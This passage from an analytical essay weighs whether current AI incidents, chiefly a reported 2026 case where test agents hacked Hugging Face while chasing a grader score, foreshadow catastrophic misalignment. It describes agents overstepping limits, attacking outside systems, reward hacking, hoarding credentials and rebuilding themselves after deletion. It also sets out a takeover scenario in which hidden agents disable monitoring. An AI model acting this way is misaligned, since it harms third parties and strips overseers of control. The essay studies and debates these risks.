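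Cotra's figure of 50% is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to takeover. But the comparison shows that the worst known behaviour became much worse within a year. This matters because a catastrophe would be a worst case, whether it came from agents being more inclined to misbehave or from there being more of them.

### Alexander's confirmed prediction

In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, somebody tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the whole world into paperclips, killing everyone. Alexander recalls that this story had fallen out of favour over the past five years. Chatbots learned by predicting human text, and many people thought a model imitating a kind person would be kind, with no goal of its own to take too far. *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped to write, called this a temporary reprieve. Companies wanted agents,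 so they would begin to train models to succeed at long tasks. The models would then come to "want" to succeed at the task in front of them, to repeat actions that had worked before, and to gain abilities useful for success in general.

Alexander made this forecast a month before METR's findings came out, and they fit it well. The agents pursued the grader of their current task, fell back on habits that had appeared in training, such as using message boards, and hoarded credentials without a clear use for them. Some agents were also willing to sacrifice their own runs, which fits less well because a model that cares only about its own task should not do that. This willingness had limits, however, and the agent that started one series of risky experiments on the grader backed out when its own turn came because it put the chance of ruining its run above 10%.

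Policy institutes make the same argument. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology describes exercises it ran in 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI company. In those exercises, monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

A correct forecast is strong evidence for a view only if people with rival views predicted something else. The July attack is strong evidence against the view that a model's common sense would stop it from hacking a company over a test score. It is much weaker evidence against the view that sloppy engineering is to blame, because people who hold that view also expected AI systems to exploit badly designed tests. A decade ago, a boat-racing program mentioned in OpenAI's report circled to collect the same targets and never finished the race. Alexander concedes that models had been cheating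 on benchmarks for years and had recently become expert hackers, so nobody should have been surprised by the combination.

Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beatrice Nolan for Fortune's *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models had pursued their assigned goal in an unexpected way rather than deviating from it. Alexander replies to remarks like this that misalignment was always going to look that way, since the paperclip maker was also "only doing what it was told". Mowshowitz compares the excuse to that of an employee who robs banks after being told to make money. They are right that literal obedience is no defence, and in this case the agents did not even obey literally. But calling the July attack misalignment does not make the rest of the paperclip story any more likely.

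### Incidents as public arguments

In March 2026, four months before the intrusion, David Krueger published *Rogue AI is already here* in Fortune. Krueger, who objected to the accident–misuse contrast in 2023, has since founded a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. The article describes three incidents in three weeks, which Krueger calls a pattern: an agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails despite orders to stop, and a Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

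The emails fit the claim best because the agent acted against an explicit instruction. The cryptocurrency case fits worst, since Krueger admits that "we have no idea why" it happened, and we cannot infer a motive from an unexplained event. Krueger also doesn't say how many agents behaved well. If people had set agents ten million tasks in those three weeks, for example, three incidents would be about one in 3.3 million tasks. The rate of three in three weeks reflects how often such incidents are reported in the news, which would rise if agents became more popular or reporters more interested. Krueger points out that developers have no duty to report such incidents, which is one reason outsiders cannot supply the number of agents that behaved well.

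The article makes a better argument about capability. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail and ruin a professor, and few people worried because it could not carry out the threat. Agents now have the means to carry out such threats. This argument does not depend on the three incidents, but it does not justify Krueger's conclusion that the debate about rogue AI "can now be laid to rest".

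Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told Nolan that recent leading models "demonstrate far higher rates of misalignment than previous models", but the article has no figures for that comparison. According to Mowshowitz, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of its tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, and that in at least half of Sol's cases the model had noticed the rule it was breaking. These rates are high, but the institute found similar rates in the older GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so its figures only weakly support Bengio's claim of a steep rise.

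Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, applied the common-cause argument to chatbots. In Dan Milmo's *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (2025) for the Guardian, Soares discusses Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and calls the case "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic if these AIs grow smarter". The case fits his claim in that OpenAI did not want its chatbot to behave as it did. But his remark does not account for the possibility that developers will fix the fault.

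The models have since grown smarter, and this harm has shrunk. Transluce, an independent lab that evaluates AI systems, tested several generations of chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. Platformer reports that GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of chats and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 6%. GPT-4o explicitly endorsed suicide in 2% of cases, while the leading developers' current models never did. Companies facing lawsuits were evidently able to train away much of this behaviour. Soares could answer that they treated a symptom, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. The improvement and the attack are both evidence, and a campaigner who mentions only the attack gives an incomplete account.

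80,000 Hours is more careful than Krueger about numbers. It reports that the AI Security Institute's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, and it gives the total number of runs in which Anthropic's three incidents occurred. But it does not mention that OpenAI had switched off its usual filters for the July test, or that a commercial setup could cut the attack rate a hundredfold. Readers who learn only that "we are losing control of AI agents" will probably overestimate the danger from the products they use.

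METR keeps its own list of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This list also omits the total number of agent runs, so it can't be used to calculate how often such incidents happen. It is still useful for finding causes, and METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

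### The chimpanzee and the swan

A year before the intrusion, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI Security Institute, criticised the evidence for scheming and compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, saw a swan and signed "water bird". Her trainers took this for an invented phrase, but did not work out how often such a pairing would come up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim may have learned only that signing busily brought food sooner.

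Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. It relies on anecdotes, such as the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Some studies have poor controls. In one, models hid dangerous knowledge after the experimenters told them to, which obedient models would also do. Other studies have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They might treat it as sinister when a model wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down, though a model might waver in the same way over a harmless choice, such as between two desserts. Finally, researchers write that models "pretend" or are "willing" to do harm, when the models may only be playing a role, as an actor plays a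 gangster.

Krueger's article has some of these faults, since it cites an Anthropic test in which AI systems were "willing to kill to survive" without describing how the experimenters set it up. Summerfield and colleagues still take the risks seriously, and say this is why they want better methods.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers accepted much of this, agreeing that anyone who claims a model is likely to misbehave needs good controls, because experimenters can produce almost any tendency by asking for it. But the researcher argued that a single case is enough to disprove a developer's claim that its model always follows the rules. The researcher also rejected the complaint about language, arguing that even if a model is only playing a character, that character is the helpful assistant that companies sell, so what it wants and believes matters.

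The July intrusion escapes some of these objections. Nobody wrote a sinister scenario for the agents, their instructions prohibited what they did, and the investigators had plenty of transcripts to count from. Controls are still scarce, and the dispute about language continues. In *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that calling the models rogue credits them with an intent they do not have and lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. But words like "believe" help explain what happened here. The agents kept working for days after they could have passed because of a false belief about the grader.

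The comparison with apes also fails in an important way. When Terrace showed that Nim might simply be doing whatever brought food, the larger claim about language collapsed. Summerfield and colleagues liken Nim's behaviour to reward hacking. But if the agents in July were simply doing whatever brought a high score, that undermines only the claim that they were scheming. Alexander and Yudkowsky had predicted reward hacking, and it was enough to get the agents into another company's servers.

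### From mishap to catastrophe

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites, distinguishes AI that misbehaves from AI that goes rogue, which means it has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, the July agents misbehaved but did not go rogue. Cotra describes how later agents might go further. In Cotra's scenario, agents inside an AI company start new agents that no person launched or is watching. This hidden group disables the monitoring, recruits each new model the company trains, and gradually gains control of AI development as staff hand over more of the work. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same systems.

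The July events support parts of this story. Hugging Face reported that the attackers had built a fleet of agents across 11 machines, and that the fleet restarted itself when anyone deleted part of it. The agents that later gained control of an OpenAI cluster came from a separate test and used a different model, but they found the earlier agents' message board and built on their work. An aim can therefore pass from one set of agents to another without anyone intending it.

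But the agents barely thought about people. The ones that took over OpenAI's cluster were so noisy that the company's security team noticed and quickly shut them down. Cotra calls this inattention to people the most important mitigating fact, but suspects it is fragile. The agents got their plans from a paper describing an automated grader. If they had read that humans check the transcripts, they might have tried just as hard to deceive humans. This is plausible, since the same models write letters and give relationship advice, but nobody has tested it.

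Cotra's story also requires a motive that outlasts the task. The existence proof does not provide one, because the events in July were a contest over a test score. The common-cause argument might provide one if training on longer tasks produces longer-lasting aims, though developers would have to miss the change or fail to correct it. Cotra describes another way such a motive could arise, in which agents with an impossible task set up a hidden group to help them cheat, and the group then keeps itself going.

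Alexander argues that a mild first case is not reassuring, just as a patient whose first symptom of cancer is a slight cough should not conclude that the cancer is mild. But doctors know how cancer progresses because they have seen many earlier patients, and nobody has seen score-seeking progress to takeover. In making the comparison, Alexander assumes this progression, which the trend and the forecast are supposed to establish.

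Cotra's six months end in late February 2027. Finding a hidden group of agents inside an AI company before then would make the case that present-day harms are early evidence of misalignment much stronger. If nobody finds one, how reassuring that is will depend on how thoroughly people have looked, since a group that hid successfully wouldn't appear in the public record.

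## The case that AI harms come from people and companies, not machine goals

People who reject the early-evidence view tend to argue, often all at once, that organisations will weed out dangerous systems before trusting them with anything important, that talk of "rogue" AI shifts blame away from companies, and that a statistical program cannot have goals. These three arguments need separate answers because any one could be right even if the others were wrong. For example, a company might be wholly to blame for a system that does have goals, and a system without goals could pass every test and then do great damage.

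### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest version of the sceptical view in "AI as Normal Technology", their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through the economy over decades and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They expect the worst effects to be familiar ones, such as lost jobs, entrenched discrimination and mass surveillance. In their view, these harms arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, and AI amplifies problems that society already has.

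They also argue that developers cannot make a model safe in isolation, because whether an action is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, a fraudster who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password might ask a model to collect public details about the employee, then to write a persuasive email. Each request could equally have come from a marketing department, and only the fraudster's own software connects them. A model that refused these requests would also have to refuse similar ones from marketers.

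This argument is convincing about misuse, but it does not extend to misalignment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had the context they needed, and many of them wrote that they were not authorised to attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further observation could settle whether it is. They think it resembles the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and better measurements resolved the question. They think research can likewise check the assumptions behind the case for catastrophe. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because an analyst who puts its probability at 10% over the next decade is mostly allowing for events that nobody can foresee, so further observation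 will not help much.

The comparison holds only in part. Researchers can measure whether agents respect limits, and the July transcripts were one such measurement. But whether a catastrophe follows also depends on how hard companies compete, what they connect their agents to and who else gets the technology. Nobody can measure those things in advance, any more than they can measure the causes of the next war. A speculative risk can still deserve urgent attention, as a 2% chance of an asteroid strike did.

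### The adoption argument

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the paperclip story mainly because they cannot see how such a machine would get any power. In their example, somebody sends a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop "as quickly as possible". If it takes the order too literally, it may ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owner will then shut it down and redesign it. A company will want to see an AI system work reliably on something less important before putting it in charge of something important, so a system that lacks common sense will fail long before it is in a position to do great harm. They regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology.

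Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is driverless cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and leads the industry, while Cruise moved faster, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. They believe that the safety records helped cause these outcomes, and that the threat of losing a licence pushes companies to take safety seriously.

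The argument works only if the fault shows up in minor uses, somebody traces the harm to the system, and the owner acts on it, none of which is guaranteed.

Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made the tests much easier than predicting sepsis in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models. The case also shows that a system can pass its early tests and then be used for important decisions despite a serious fault.

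Rare faults are even harder to catch. Suppose a company tries an agent on 10,000 minor tasks. A fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks will almost certainly show up, but one that appears once in a million has about a 1% chance of showing up. If the company then runs the agent on 10 million important tasks, it should expect about ten failures from the rarer fault.

Companies also keep systems in use despite known faults. Critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers to test unfinished driving software, and when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, it was still unclear how much this would hurt the company. They concede that market forces have arguably failed with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, so companies have had less reason to fix them.

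OpenAI's conduct before the July attack is a more direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of "immediate shutdown and redesign", because its agents behaved much like the robot that steals paperclips. The company's response fell far short of that expectation. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened over 64 days. OpenAI shut nothing down after the first warning signs on 26 May. On 5 July an alert showed that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the package service, but OpenAI still resumed the tests two days later. It did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and it found one last copy still running on 29 July.

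Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls that their rivals do without. If he is right, the market can reward carelessness, at least until something goes badly wrong.

The harm also came before anyone had adopted the main model, because OpenAI was still testing it. According to the adoption argument, bad systems fail safely in tests, but the July test harmed another company.

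### How Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds

Two months before the attack, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). Thompson accepted their view of AI's effect on jobs but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens those who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Stopping companies from releasing capable models would do at least the first two. They would rather make society resilient, for example by helping schools and hospitals find and fix weaknesses in their software.

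The essay concedes that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything, so the adoption argument does not apply to misuse. After July, it also does not apply to an AI company testing its own models.

Their criteria also apply differently to the July attack. When a criminal misuses a product, restricting the AI company looks unfair because the company did not commit the crime. But in July the agents were OpenAI's own and no criminal was involved, so restricting OpenAI would have targeted the party responsible.

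By September, Kapoor and Narayanan had revised their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, because they had underplayed how uneven its abilities are. The admission about precautions matters a good deal because the adoption argument relies on them first.

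They still see the incidents mainly as security failures. They say known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they no longer think control only requires applying old methods. They expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it, and they think extra money would do more good there than in alignment research.

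Kapoor and Narayanan also say the incidents give some support to what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, so society had time to react. This is a fair point against people who expect the first sign of trouble to be a catastrophe. However, the public didn't learn until September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems in May. According to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), Google announced on 18 September that its Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies, also in May. A four-month delay is tolerable if agents improve slowly, but much more dangerous if they improve as fast as they did in 2026.

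### Who gets the blame

In interview remarks published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said the word "rogue" benefits the company by excusing it and by presenting its models as "extremely powerful and unstoppable". She thinks OpenAI simply neglected basic engineering.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a similar complaint in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. Cools pointed out that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and said that the system "followed specific instructions". OpenAI did prompt the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. But on METR's account, the instructions also prohibited what the agents did, so Cools was right only about the safeguards.

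Nguyen and colleagues advise investigators to start with what managers knew on each date and what they decided to do. They fear that an inquiry that starts with why a model behaved as it did will end up treating the incident as new and unforeseeable, which is what a company's lawyers would want. They also think it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Their advice is good for deciding who should be held liable, but less useful for deciding whether to expect more such attacks, because investigators who never ask why the agents behaved as they did will not find out whether training is making the behaviour more common.

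The columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied to such arguments in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Newton agrees that attributing intentions to models can hide the part people played. But AI companies can be responsible for what their models do even if they do not fully control them. Similarly, the law has long held people who keep tigers responsible for what the animals do when they escape, although nobody controls what a tiger wants.

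Blaming the model is also a poor excuse. If OpenAI knew that its agents were prone to break rules, leaving them unattended was more reckless than if it had thought them harmless. Authorities have also opened inquiries despite the description of the agents as "rogue". Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states. They complain that much of the public discussion of these inquiries repeats the rogue-agent story, which could still lead to lighter penalties, but the investigators are clearly examining the company.

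Negligence also cannot explain everything. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people in the field had done the same for years. Saxe thinks the models have become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. This is evidence that models are more capable, but it does not establish that they tend to behave differently. It does mean that the old precautions are no longer good enough.

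Some sceptics go further and treat the alarm as advertising. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that journalists uncritically accepted an industry story about powerful agents, when the agents had merely followed a logical path to an outside server that OpenAI had failed to close off. That path included breaking into Hugging Face through previously unknown flaws, so "hacking" seems a fair word. Newton calls the idea of a publicity stunt ridiculous, since OpenAI's models attacked a business partner, the company failed to notice for days and law enforcement got involved. Newton finds it more plausible that OpenAI might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities, but doubts that the gain would outweigh the damage.

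There is also evidence that people who don't sell AI worry about it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey is a good answer to the charge that such worries are insincere, but it does not show that the researchers are right. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, accepts in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that insiders believe their own warnings, but sees no reason for anyone else to believe them.

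OpenAI may well prefer to call its agents "rogue", but its motives for doing so are a poor guide to what the agents are like. Outsiders have read the agents' transcripts, which are better evidence.

### Can a statistical program have a goal?

*Models Don't Go Rogue*, by Eryk Salvaggio in Cybernetic Forests, explains how a model could end up attacking a company without anything like a mind. A language model works by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Developers then train it on questions whose answers a computer can check, and reward text that leads to correct answers. Longer attempts are more likely to reach the answer, so training favours words such as "perhaps" and "maybe", which keep the text going, over words that would end it. When the task is impossible, the model keeps producing text and tries whatever approaches appear in it. Salvaggio notes that the message that started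 the incident included the word "perhaps" in a suggestion that the answer might be online.

Critics have long called language models "stochastic parrots" because they use probability to repeat patterns from their training data. Salvaggio calls OpenAI's 1,200 agents a "stochastic flock" because copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Salvaggio worries more that talk of machine minds draws attention away from the people who built the system, removed its safeguards and did not watch it.

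This is a plausible account of how the behaviour arose, and it resembles what safety researchers say about reward hacking. But describing the mechanism does not rule out a goal in the everyday sense. A chess program only does arithmetic, yet an opponent will predict its moves far better by assuming it is trying to win than by thinking about the arithmetic. In this sense, a system has a goal if it finds another route to the same result when somebody blocks the first. The July agents did this repeatedly. For example, when engineers wiped the agents' message board, the agents had a new one within a day of the tests resuming.

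Misalignment requires no more than this. It becomes dangerous when the behaviour persists after people try to correct it, whether or not the system has any inner experience. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) similarly defines loss of control by what a model does and whether an operator can still contain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) borrows a method from engineers who work on safety-critical systems. These engineers treat people, rules and machines as one structure that keeps a process within limits, and look for places where that structure could fail. They can use this method without deciding whether the machine wants anything, and it takes managers into account, as Salvaggio would like.

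In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), the philosopher Ken Archer and the computer science student Nobel Suhendra argue that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory. Such an AI would be generally intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to see that a command had become absurd. They argue that a truly general intelligence would step back and question the command. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story they are given and can never find the story itself absurd. In their view, a model that seems to go rogue has reached the limit of its general intelligence.

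The contradiction disappears if general intelligence comes in degrees. The July agents could find unknown flaws in another company's systems and still pursue a worthless score. Some agents refused to take part, which is hard to explain if models cannot question a plan at all. If Archer and Suhendra are right that models cannot question a plan, a more capable model would carry out an absurd plan more effectively, which is what the paperclip story warns about. They accept that AI systems pose risks, but their argument gives no reason to think those risks are smaller.

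The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the July agents as three successive "secret AI civilizations". *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who objected to this way of writing but agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". The objection is worth heeding because a civilisation has interests that outlast any one project, and nobody has shown that these agents had such interests. A reader who takes the word literally will assume the agents had a long-term motive, which is still disputed.

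### What would count against the sceptics

If "people and companies" includes everyone who builds, trains or fails to watch an AI system, no incident could count against the sceptics, because every system has a maker. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted by Common Dreams, stressed that nobody malicious had used AI to attack Hugging Face: "The AI itself was the attacker." A sceptic can accept this and still blame OpenAI. The sceptics' more specific claims are easier to test.

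| Sceptical claim | What would count against it | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners withdraw systems that misbehave before the stakes rise | An owner sees the misbehaviour and carries on | Yes, at OpenAI between May and July 2026 |
| Ordinary precautions would prevent the harm | Agents break out of a well-secured test while monitors are running | Not in the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta |
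| Dangerous tendencies become visible while the harm is small | Agents do serious damage after successfully hiding from people | Not in any incident described so far |
| Talk of goals tells us nothing useful | People who attribute goals to agents predict their behaviour better | Partly: the *AI 2027* forecast fitted July's events well |

The adoption argument has been weakened most. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that reinforcement learning aimed at a single objective over a long period often leads to misalignment, but they expected such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. In July, agents with this kind of training were both ineffective and dangerous, making no progress on their impossible tasks and breaking into another company.

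The claim about precautions is better supported. Lapses lay behind the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so none of these companies can say that it did everything right and still lost control. If agents keep breaking out of tests that OpenAI's extended monitoring now covers, carelessness will become a less convincing explanation. If they stop, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right that known methods were enough, at least for agents that are no better at hiding than those in July.

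## The case that misalignment is serious but today's harms are poor warnings of it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the people most worried about misalignment. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) writes that if anybody builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. But they tell readers not to wait for a disaster that proves them right. They think any disaster people survive will have come from a different kind of system than the one they fear, and that people may well misread it.

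### A system that could win would not fail first

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *Will there be warning shots?* in August 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, would not attack humanity so clumsily that people had time to switch it off. Any AI disaster that people live to investigate will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people will choose remedies that suit that system.

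Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to create a bioweapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might respond that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to jailbreak the model first, the companies might say that the trick worked only because the model was too stupid to notice it, and that the solution is a more intelligent model. Both responses would speed up the work that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop. A more capable model might well design vaccines faster or recognise a terrorist's request, so the companies could be right about bioweapons and still bring a worse danger closer. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that their view of how companies would respond may be too cynical.

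Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this. The terrorist's AI did what its user wanted, so the attack is very little evidence of what the AI would do unprompted. But Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the early-evidence camp that the underlying cause is current training, which gives AI systems drives nobody intended. Their *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the same website, lists examples from existing models, including cheating on coding tasks and feeding users' delusions. They find the delusions telling because the same chatbot will say, when asked in the abstract, that feeding delusions is harmful.

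The weak point is the assumption that an AI will attack only when it can win. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon with a model that has different aims might attack even with a 10% chance of success. The attack would probably fail, and people would have their warning. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system could be very good at hacking but bad at judging its own chances. Agents like the July ones, which misjudged a test's grader, could also misjudge a government.

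### What weak systems reveal about strong ones

This view combines two claims. The first is that the failures of weak AI systems are poor evidence of how strong ones will behave, and the second is that people will draw the wrong lesson even from good evidence. If the first is true, engineers cannot learn what they need from incidents, however carefully they study them. If only the second is true, engineers can learn plenty, but it will be hard to get companies and governments to act on it.

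Yudkowsky and Soares support the evidential claim with an analogy. People considering a co-worker called Bob for dictator of their country could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the job. His good conduct there would reveal little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still throw him out. Similarly, an AI too weak to take over has never had to choose whether to do so, and developers cannot safely test one that is strong enough.

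Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that AI is improving continuously, so nobody will have to jump straight from the town to the country. In the comments, he imagines a series of Bobs who start as interns and rise to manage teams, then perhaps run a town and a province. For a catastrophe to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly, at a stage when AI systems do nothing else perfectly. Barak thinks it far more likely that people will see increasingly large failures, though they might explain them away.

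Another participant replied that the schemers researchers catch may be a biased sample. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide their aims once they reach one level of ability, but could take over only at a much higher level. Researchers would then catch schemers only below the first level and have none to study between the two. Systems that can't hide their aims well may also differ in other ways from those that can. This is a good reason to doubt that methods for catching today's systems will catch later ones.

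The limited abilities of current models are a weaker reason to ignore today's failures, because weak and strong systems share training methods. If a developer spends months trying to remove a known fault and fails, that is evidence about its methods, and the evidence also applies to the next model if it is built the same way, however weak the current one is. Yudkowsky and Soares use this argument. They point out that chatbots were still flattering users in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide, and say that companies retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare without finding out what caused it. A participant in the discussion of Barak's post argued that developers should get such failures close to zero in existing models before building stronger ones.

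By the same reasoning, successes are informative too. Transluce measured a sharp fall in chatbots' encouragement of delusions, which is evidence that developers can reduce a known fault, though they have not eliminated it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. The writer Duncan Sabien objects in *Asking Nicely* (2026) that a model that seems more aligned after an incident may not be.

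Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give failures a lot of weight and successes very little, which can be reasonable. Suppose a safe model would behave well in 99% of tests, and a dangerous one, which can usually detect when to behave well, would do so in 95%. A bad result would be five times as likely from the dangerous model. A good result would be 0.96 times as likely, so it would barely lower the odds of danger. But fifty independent good results would cut those odds to about an eighth of their original value. They would be much weaker evidence if the dangerous model could recognise tests, because its good results would then share a cause.

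Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory impossible to refute. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. They compare the remaining suspicion to the fear that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office means to poison everybody. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats good behaviour as worthless evidence. But if the office had already caught the colleague cheating and lying about it, some suspicion would be sensible. Barnett and colleagues reply that the misbehaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list looks human, not alien. That matters less here than the fact that developers did not want the behaviour and had trouble removing it.

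The evidential claim might still hold if superintelligence came from a method unlike today's, a possibility Yudkowsky and Soares raise. Barak replies that superintelligence would then probably be further off, so there would be less to fear from current work. This is right unless AI systems quickly find the new method themselves. If superintelligence comes from methods like today's, the evidential claim is true mainly of good behaviour. A model's obedience is weak reassurance if it could not have got away with disobeying, but a fault that developers cannot train out of it is a real warning.

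### Whether people would learn the right lesson

Soares treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a test of the social claim. In 2021 he was urging fellow campaigners to improve governments' handling of biological risks, as practice for AI. An obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The pandemic had killed millions, scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak, and the research had no large industry behind it. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares reported that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI has much richer defenders, so he expected an AI disaster to prompt even less change. By August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares found the research largely unrestricted worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

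One pandemic is a small sample, and readers of Soares's post offered counterexamples. Governments and companies fixed their computers before the year 2000, publicly funded astronomers track dangerous asteroids, and the United States paid to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Another reader observed that activists normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years, so Soares may have judged the campaign too early.

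Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A shock can therefore help advance whatever plan is ready. They conclude that people who want a ban on superintelligence should prepare now, before a disaster happens. The social claim is then a prediction about an unprepared public, and it could stop being true if people prepare.

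Writers on AI safety forums have sorted possible disasters by whether they would lead to action on superintelligence. To do so, a disaster must be shocking, sudden and surprising, come early enough to matter, and make people blame AI and want less of it. A workable policy must also be ready. The table lists some of the difficulties they found.

| Disaster | Why people might not blame AI development | Likely response |
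|---|---|---|
| A pandemic from a pathogen that somebody designed with AI | Nobody may establish its origin, and the pathogen may carry no trace of AI | More AI for vaccines and early detection |
| An AI-aided cyberattack on power, water or fuel | Such attacks are familiar from before AI agents, and a foreign enemy may take the blame | More AI for cyberdefence |
| Military AI that greatly speeds up the choice of targets | Much of it is secret, and armies have adopted it gradually | Rival armies want it too |
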